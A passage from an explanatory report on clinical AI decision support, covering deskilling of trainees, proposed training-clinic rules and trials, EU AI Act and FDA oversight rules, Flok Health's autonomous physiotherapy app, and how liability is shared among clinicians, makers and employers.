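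The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for doctors trained without AI. For sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, the figures were 12.5 and 7.1 per cent. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though the time was missing for 38 per cent of examinations. The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught them to look more thoroughly. Both groups were tested without the system, which is the kind of test that matters most, and the result is the opposite of the Polish finding.

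The study compares only six doctors, three trained with AI and three without, so its 6,000 patients make the evidence look stronger than it is. Six people can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if training with AI made no difference, the three best doctors would all end up in the AI group one time in 20. The researchers also used existing records and didn't randomise the training, so the doctors in the AI group may have been more careful to begin with.

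Alerts could still help endoscopists learn, because without AI, they usually never find out that they missed a polyp. A mark on the screen immediately shows them what they overlooked and where, and the laboratory can later confirm what it was. A trainee who receives this feedback hundreds of times could well get better at spotting polyps.

A treatment recommendation gives much weaker feedback. If a student plans manual therapy and the system recommends exercise, the student learns that the recommendation differs from the plan, but no laboratory test can settle which was right. Over time, the student may mainly learn to predict the system's recommendations. To teach more than that, the system would have to give reasons the student can check against the patient, or show what later happened to many similar patients, though comparing those outcomes would be subject to confounding by indication.

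Performing better with a system switched on doesn't show that a clinician has learned. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools trials that compare trainees with and without AI during the examination itself, so it doesn't show whether they learned. The inexperienced Norwegians improved with AI and then lost most or all of the gain. The Kenyan clinicians who left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching had AI Consult open at the time, so their improvement may not reflect learning either.

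### Rules for a training clinic

Most proposals for protecting trainees start with regular practice without the system. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule sessions without digital aids, and to accept that trainees will be slower and make some mistakes. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend such sessions for endoscopy, along with structured tests of competence.

One objection to these sessions is that patients miss out on the system's help. This is a real concern in colonoscopy, where randomised trials have found that AI improves detection, although many observational studies haven't. In physiotherapy, students who work without a system probably aren't depriving patients of any benefit yet, because patients in the SupportPrim trial did no better when their therapist had the system.

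For a twelve-week placement, gradual access might look like this:

| Weeks | When the student sees the recommendation | What the supervisor looks at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Never | Whether the plan follows from the examination |
| 5 to 8 | After writing a plan | What the student changed, and why |
| 9 to 12 | From the start, except on one day a week | Whether plans on the unaided day are as good as in week 4 |

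The exact weeks are arbitrary, and no trial supports this timetable over another. The Norwegian study is compatible with starting unaided, because its inexperienced doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, did more without AI in the first phase, and showed no clear loss of skill afterwards. The Krakow study is a reason not to be too strict, since its trainees used AI while still learning and seem to have done well.

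Supervisors also need to ask students how they use the system. El Tarhouny and Farghaly suggest having trainees explain their reasoning and how the system influenced it, and assessing the process as well as the answer. For the woman with back pain, a supervisor could ask two questions that a student who has only read the screen will struggle to answer: "What did you find when you examined her that fits this recommendation?" and "What would have made you reject it?"

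Students often know the technology better than their supervisors do. This is less of a problem than it seems, because both questions are about the patient. A supervisor who has never opened the software can still tell whether the student has tested the strength in the patient's legs.

Finally, clinics should regularly assess people without the system. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as two separate indicators, for qualified staff as well as trainees. This suits a whole department but works badly for one person if it relies on patients' results. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one in a single endoscopist, a centre would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after.

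Standard cases are more practical for physiotherapy. Every six months, each therapist could watch the same few videos of patients, read the notes and write a plan, and two colleagues could score the plans without knowing who wrote them. The test should include one or two cases where the local system is known to give poor advice. The test wouldn't cover hands-on skills, so students should also examine a real patient or an actor.

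These rules are sensible guesses. El Tarhouny and Farghaly acknowledge that evidence on deskilling in health care is limited and fragmented, including evidence on when it happens and to whom. A training clinic that adopts the rules should keep the results of its unaided tests, because even a small set of results collected over several years would add to the evidence.

### The trial that would settle it

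Finding out whether trainees fail to gain skills requires a trial that randomises their access to a treatment recommender and then tests them all without it months later. For example, one group of physiotherapy students would go through their placements without recommendations, a second would see recommendations from the first day, and a third would see them only after writing a plan. Six months after the placements, all the students would assess new patients unaided, and examiners who didn't know which group each student had been in would score their work.

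The trial would have to be larger than the one in Turkey and Spain. With 20 students in each of two groups, researchers can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 63 students in each group, and more if students learn in small classes and influence each other.

Scoring would be the hardest part, because experts often disagree about the best treatment. Examiners could give most of the marks for things that are easier to agree on, such as whether the student checked for signs of serious disease, chose a safe starting load, and said what result would make them change the plan. Some cases should be ones the system is known to get wrong. If the students with early access did worse, scattered mistakes would suggest never-skilling, while mistakes that matched the system's would suggest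 mis-skilling.

Researchers could randomise clinics of qualified physiotherapists to get the system now or a year later, and test all the therapists unaided at the start, after six months and after twelve. The clinics still waiting would be the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. Half of the therapists with the system could then lose access for a month before a final test. If their performance recovered, the problem was probably attention; otherwise, they had lost some of the skill itself.

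## Who answers for the decision, and what must the reviewing clinician be able to do?

Suppose the woman with back pain injures herself lifting a weight that a system recommended and her physiotherapist approved. The physiotherapist is accountable, meaning that the patient or a regulator can ask them to explain and justify the decision. Liability, the duty to pay compensation, is less settled. A court could place it on the physiotherapist, the clinic, the company that made the system, or more than one of them.

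### What professional bodies ask of physiotherapists

Professional bodies mostly apply existing duties to the new tools. Under the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's 46 principles on AI, physiotherapists should use only tools that fall within their own competence, and should be able to recognise wrong outputs, technical faults and poor data. In Canada, the College of Physiotherapists of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence Guide* compares AI to a support worker. A physiotherapist who isn't competent in an area of practice can't delegate it to an assistant, and so can't delegate it to software either. The College expects every AI used in physiotherapy to have a human in the loop.

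Both bodies want patients to know about the AI and agree to its use. In Alberta this consent is separate from consent to physiotherapy. The patient has to hear about the risks as well as the benefits and can withdraw consent at any time, so the physiotherapist must be ready to work without the system. The CSP adds that patients who refuse AI shouldn't lose access to care, which is hard to guarantee if a clinic has no other way to treat them.

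A line about AI on the registration form wouldn't be enough for the woman with back pain. Her physiotherapist could explain that the software compares her answers with those of past patients, that it has suggested manual therapy, and that she and the physiotherapist will decide together. She could then ask why the suggestion differs from the plan she has been following.

Physiotherapists in Alberta are also accountable for their records, including any notes that AI wrote. The College warns that AI note-takers sometimes pick up background chatter and attribute it to the patient. If a stranger's remark about cancer ended up in the woman's notes, it could set off a disease flag or change the system's next recommendation for her.

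The College expects physiotherapists to read the maker's contract, find out what happens to patients' data, and tell patients if the company stores it outside Canada. It recommends a privacy assessment before a clinic introduces a system, and a further assessment of the AI's risks. That is a lot to ask of a physiotherapist who works alone, and the College advises getting help from people who know about AI.

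### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI. A medical device that runs on AI normally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. The maker must supply the system in a way that enables the person overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
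- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

A system's output can be hard to interpret correctly. For example, an imitation model's score predicts what clinicians would prescribe, not whether the treatment will work. Stopping a system safely also takes planning. If one that adjusts home exercises stops halfway through a programme, the patient needs to know whether to continue with the last approved plan or rest until someone calls.

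Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision. It requires two people to separately confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and the law allows exceptions to this.

The duty on automation bias is fairly weak, because people can be aware of a bias and still act on it. As an earlier section described, physicians with 20 hours of AI training did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can't check whether a tired therapist would press a stop button, only that the button works.

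A clinic could roughly estimate how well its therapists catch wrong recommendations by planting errors in a practice version of the system. Suppose it mixes 20 wrong recommendations with 180 sound ones, and a therapist catches 12 of the 20. The therapist caught 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. The clinic should therefore pool results from several therapists before drawing conclusions. It should also count how many sound recommendations they rejected, since a therapist who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors.

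The clinic has legal duties too. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance firm's guide, summarises Article 26, which requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to give them "the necessary support". Article 26 doesn't mention time, but a clinic could hardly claim to support its reviewers if it left them no time to read the recommendations.

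### When the EU rules will apply

The European Union's high-risk rules don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were running late. The law firm Freshfields lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

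The same regulation softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. A clinic could probably meet the new duty by running a course, even if some of its therapists learned nothing from it.

Systems on the market by the 2028 deadline fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that buys a system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. It isn't obvious whether retraining a system on new patients would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

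Medical devices may still be exempted from these rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry body wanted AI requirements for medical technology to be set through the existing device laws, but the deal reached in May kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would change the device laws and the AI Act's list of the product laws it works alongside. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes this change as an exemption from the Act.

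The European Parliament's health committee voted on the plan on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the warning could still be right. The plan isn't law yet, so a clinic buying a system now would be wise to require the abilities listed in Article 14 in its contract.

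### Independent review in American law

In the United States, the law makes a clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of the test for whether software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software falls outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
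- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient, in making decisions.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Under the FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, a professional doing such a review needs a plain description of how the software works and what data its developers used, and needs to know if information about the patient is missing. The FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

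There is a reasonable case that SupportPrim would meet the fourth condition, because a physiotherapist can look at the three similar patients and, in principle, at the weights behind the match. That case would be harder to make for a neural network that draws a dose curve. A system that assesses exercises from camera recordings might fail the first condition, and an app that advises patients directly would fail the third.

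This gives makers a good reason to build software that clinicians can check. But the exemption requires that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and software can qualify even if no one has time to do so. The FDA doesn't assess exempt software before sale, so the clinician's review may be the main safeguard left.

### Flok Health: treatment without a reviewer

Flok Health, a British company, has taken the clinician out of individual decisions. Its NHS patients use a smartphone app for same-day video appointments with an "AI physiotherapist" that responds to their answers. McMillan (2025), in *Flok Health’s AI technology breaks the mould*, reports that the technology was certified as a Class IIa device under EU rules. It can now assess, diagnose, treat and discharge patients with back pain without a clinician's supervision. The company's earlier technology was in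 Class I, the lowest-risk class, and couldn't make diagnostic decisions.

Makers of most Class I devices certify their own products, while a Class IIa device needs an independent assessment. The assessment is a meaningful check on safety and performance, but it doesn't show that patients recover as well as they would with a physiotherapist.

The published results are mostly about access. In a pilot in Cambridgeshire, the service took more than 2,500 back pain referrals, and waiting times for all muscle and joint conditions fell by 44 per cent in under ten weeks. Patients with other conditions, such as bad knees, benefit too because they wait less when back pain patients leave the queue. Eight in ten users rated the service as equal to or better than face-to-face physiotherapy. The pilots came before the new certification, so they presumably didn't test the version that makes diagnostic decisions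 alone.

McMillan gives no results for pain, function or missed disease, and doesn't say which patients the service excludes or how it passes a patient to a clinician. A health service would need all of this information before buying it. Missed cases of serious disease would probably be too few to show up in a satisfaction survey. Finding them would require following up discharged patients for several months and checking their hospital records.

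The company should also publish how many patients it refers to a person and how long those patients wait for a reply. The CSP asks for clear routes to a human and the option of care without AI, and both matter more when no clinician is watching.

Finn Stevenson, Flok's chief executive, argues that health needs are outgrowing the workforce and that autonomous care is "the only viable way" to meet them at scale. He has a point about need, because a patient who waits months for a physiotherapist goes untreated in the meantime. But "only" is too strong, because in the trial with American veterans, a learned system cut therapist time by more than half while therapists still made some of the calls.

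Responsibility is in one respect clearer at Flok than in a clinic with a reviewer, because no physiotherapist approved the plan and so none can be blamed for missing an error. Flok both made the system and provides the care, and the CSP suggests that when no human is involved, manufacturers may be liable for safeguards such as spotting signs of serious disease.

### Does a named reviewer make care safer?

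The argument for naming a reviewer is sensible. A physiotherapist can notice things the system has no record of. Someone whose licence is at stake has a strong reason to check the system's recommendations, and the patient knows whom to ask if something goes wrong.

However, all of this assumes that the reviewer can check the recommendations. Suppose a system makes 10 dangerous recommendations in every 1,000. In one clinic, physiotherapists examine each patient and catch 8 of the 10. In another, the physiotherapists have a minute per case and no access to the full notes, and they catch 2. Both clinics' records show that a named physiotherapist approved or rejected every recommendation, but the second clinic lets through four times as many dangerous ones.

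When a patient is harmed in the second clinic, investigators will find that a physiotherapist approved the treatment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Naming a reviewer could even make care less safe, because the system's maker may put less effort into removing errors that a clinician is supposed to catch, and the employer may drop its other checks.

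In the Alberta guide, the College holds physiotherapists responsible for their care and expects them to spot unsuitable treatment plans. Yet in the same entry on treatment plans, it warns that clinicians can't evaluate how the AI is functioning or whether it is making errors.

Clinicians can catch obvious errors without understanding how the system works. A physiotherapist doesn't need to understand the physics of a scanner to notice that a report describes the wrong knee, or understand a neural network to see that a load is too heavy for someone with brittle bones. But they can't catch a dose that is only slightly wrong this way.

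Some errors are also too rare for one clinician to recognise as a pattern. Suppose a system recommends too heavy a load for 1 patient in 200. A physiotherapist who gets 40 recommendations a month will meet the error about once every five months and will probably treat it as an odd case. A maker whose system gives 10,000 recommendations a month will have about 50 examples every month. It would be unfair to leave the physiotherapist to discover a fault that the maker can reasonably be expected to look for.

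### Sharing responsibility with the maker and the employer

The best reply to the objection is to keep the named reviewer but hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed. If the woman's notes showed a recent fracture and her physiotherapist had time to read them but approved heavy lifting without doing so, the physiotherapist is mostly at fault. If a software update made the system ignore fractures, the maker is mostly at fault. If the clinic cut reviews to a minute each after its staff warned that this was unsafe, the clinic should answer for that.

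The CSP describes liability for AI as "emerging and not fully established". It suggests that liability could fall on developers when an app malfunctions, on clinicians when they misjudge whether an app suits a patient, and even on patients when they ignore the instructions. The CSP's insurance policy doesn't specifically address AI, though the CSP regards using AI as part of physiotherapy practice. A physiotherapist would do well to ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers a particular system.

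A new EU product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective system without proving that the maker was careless. A clinician's failure to notice the defect doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may try to recover some of the money from the clinic.

When several parties share responsibility, each may blame the others. A clinic can reduce this risk by agreeing on specific duties before anyone uses the system. The table shows one way to divide them.

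| What the reviewing clinician must be able to do | What the maker should provide | What the employer should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the recommendation | The method, the patients it learned from, and its known weaknesses | Training with local cases, including wrong recommendations |
| Check it against the patient | The facts it used, and any that are missing | Full notes, and time to examine the patient |
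| Refuse it | An override that takes no more effort than acceptance | No acceptance targets, and no penalty for a reasoned override |
| Stop using the system | A safe way to pause it | A plan for working without it |
| Report a fault | A named contact, and a search for similar cases | Someone who can suspend the system the same day |

The clinician is responsible for using these things, staying competent, and speaking up when something is missing. The CSP also wants employers to consult staff and unions before introducing AI, which would be a good time to settle how long a review should take.

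The software should also let a physiotherapist mark a recommendation as "not reviewed". If accepting and rejecting are the only choices, a physiotherapist who runs out of time has to claim a judgement they never made. If a physiotherapist with 270 sessions a week marks 60 of them as not reviewed, the employer can see that the caseload is too high and has to decide what to do about it. No recommendation marked this way should reach a patient until someone has reviewed it.
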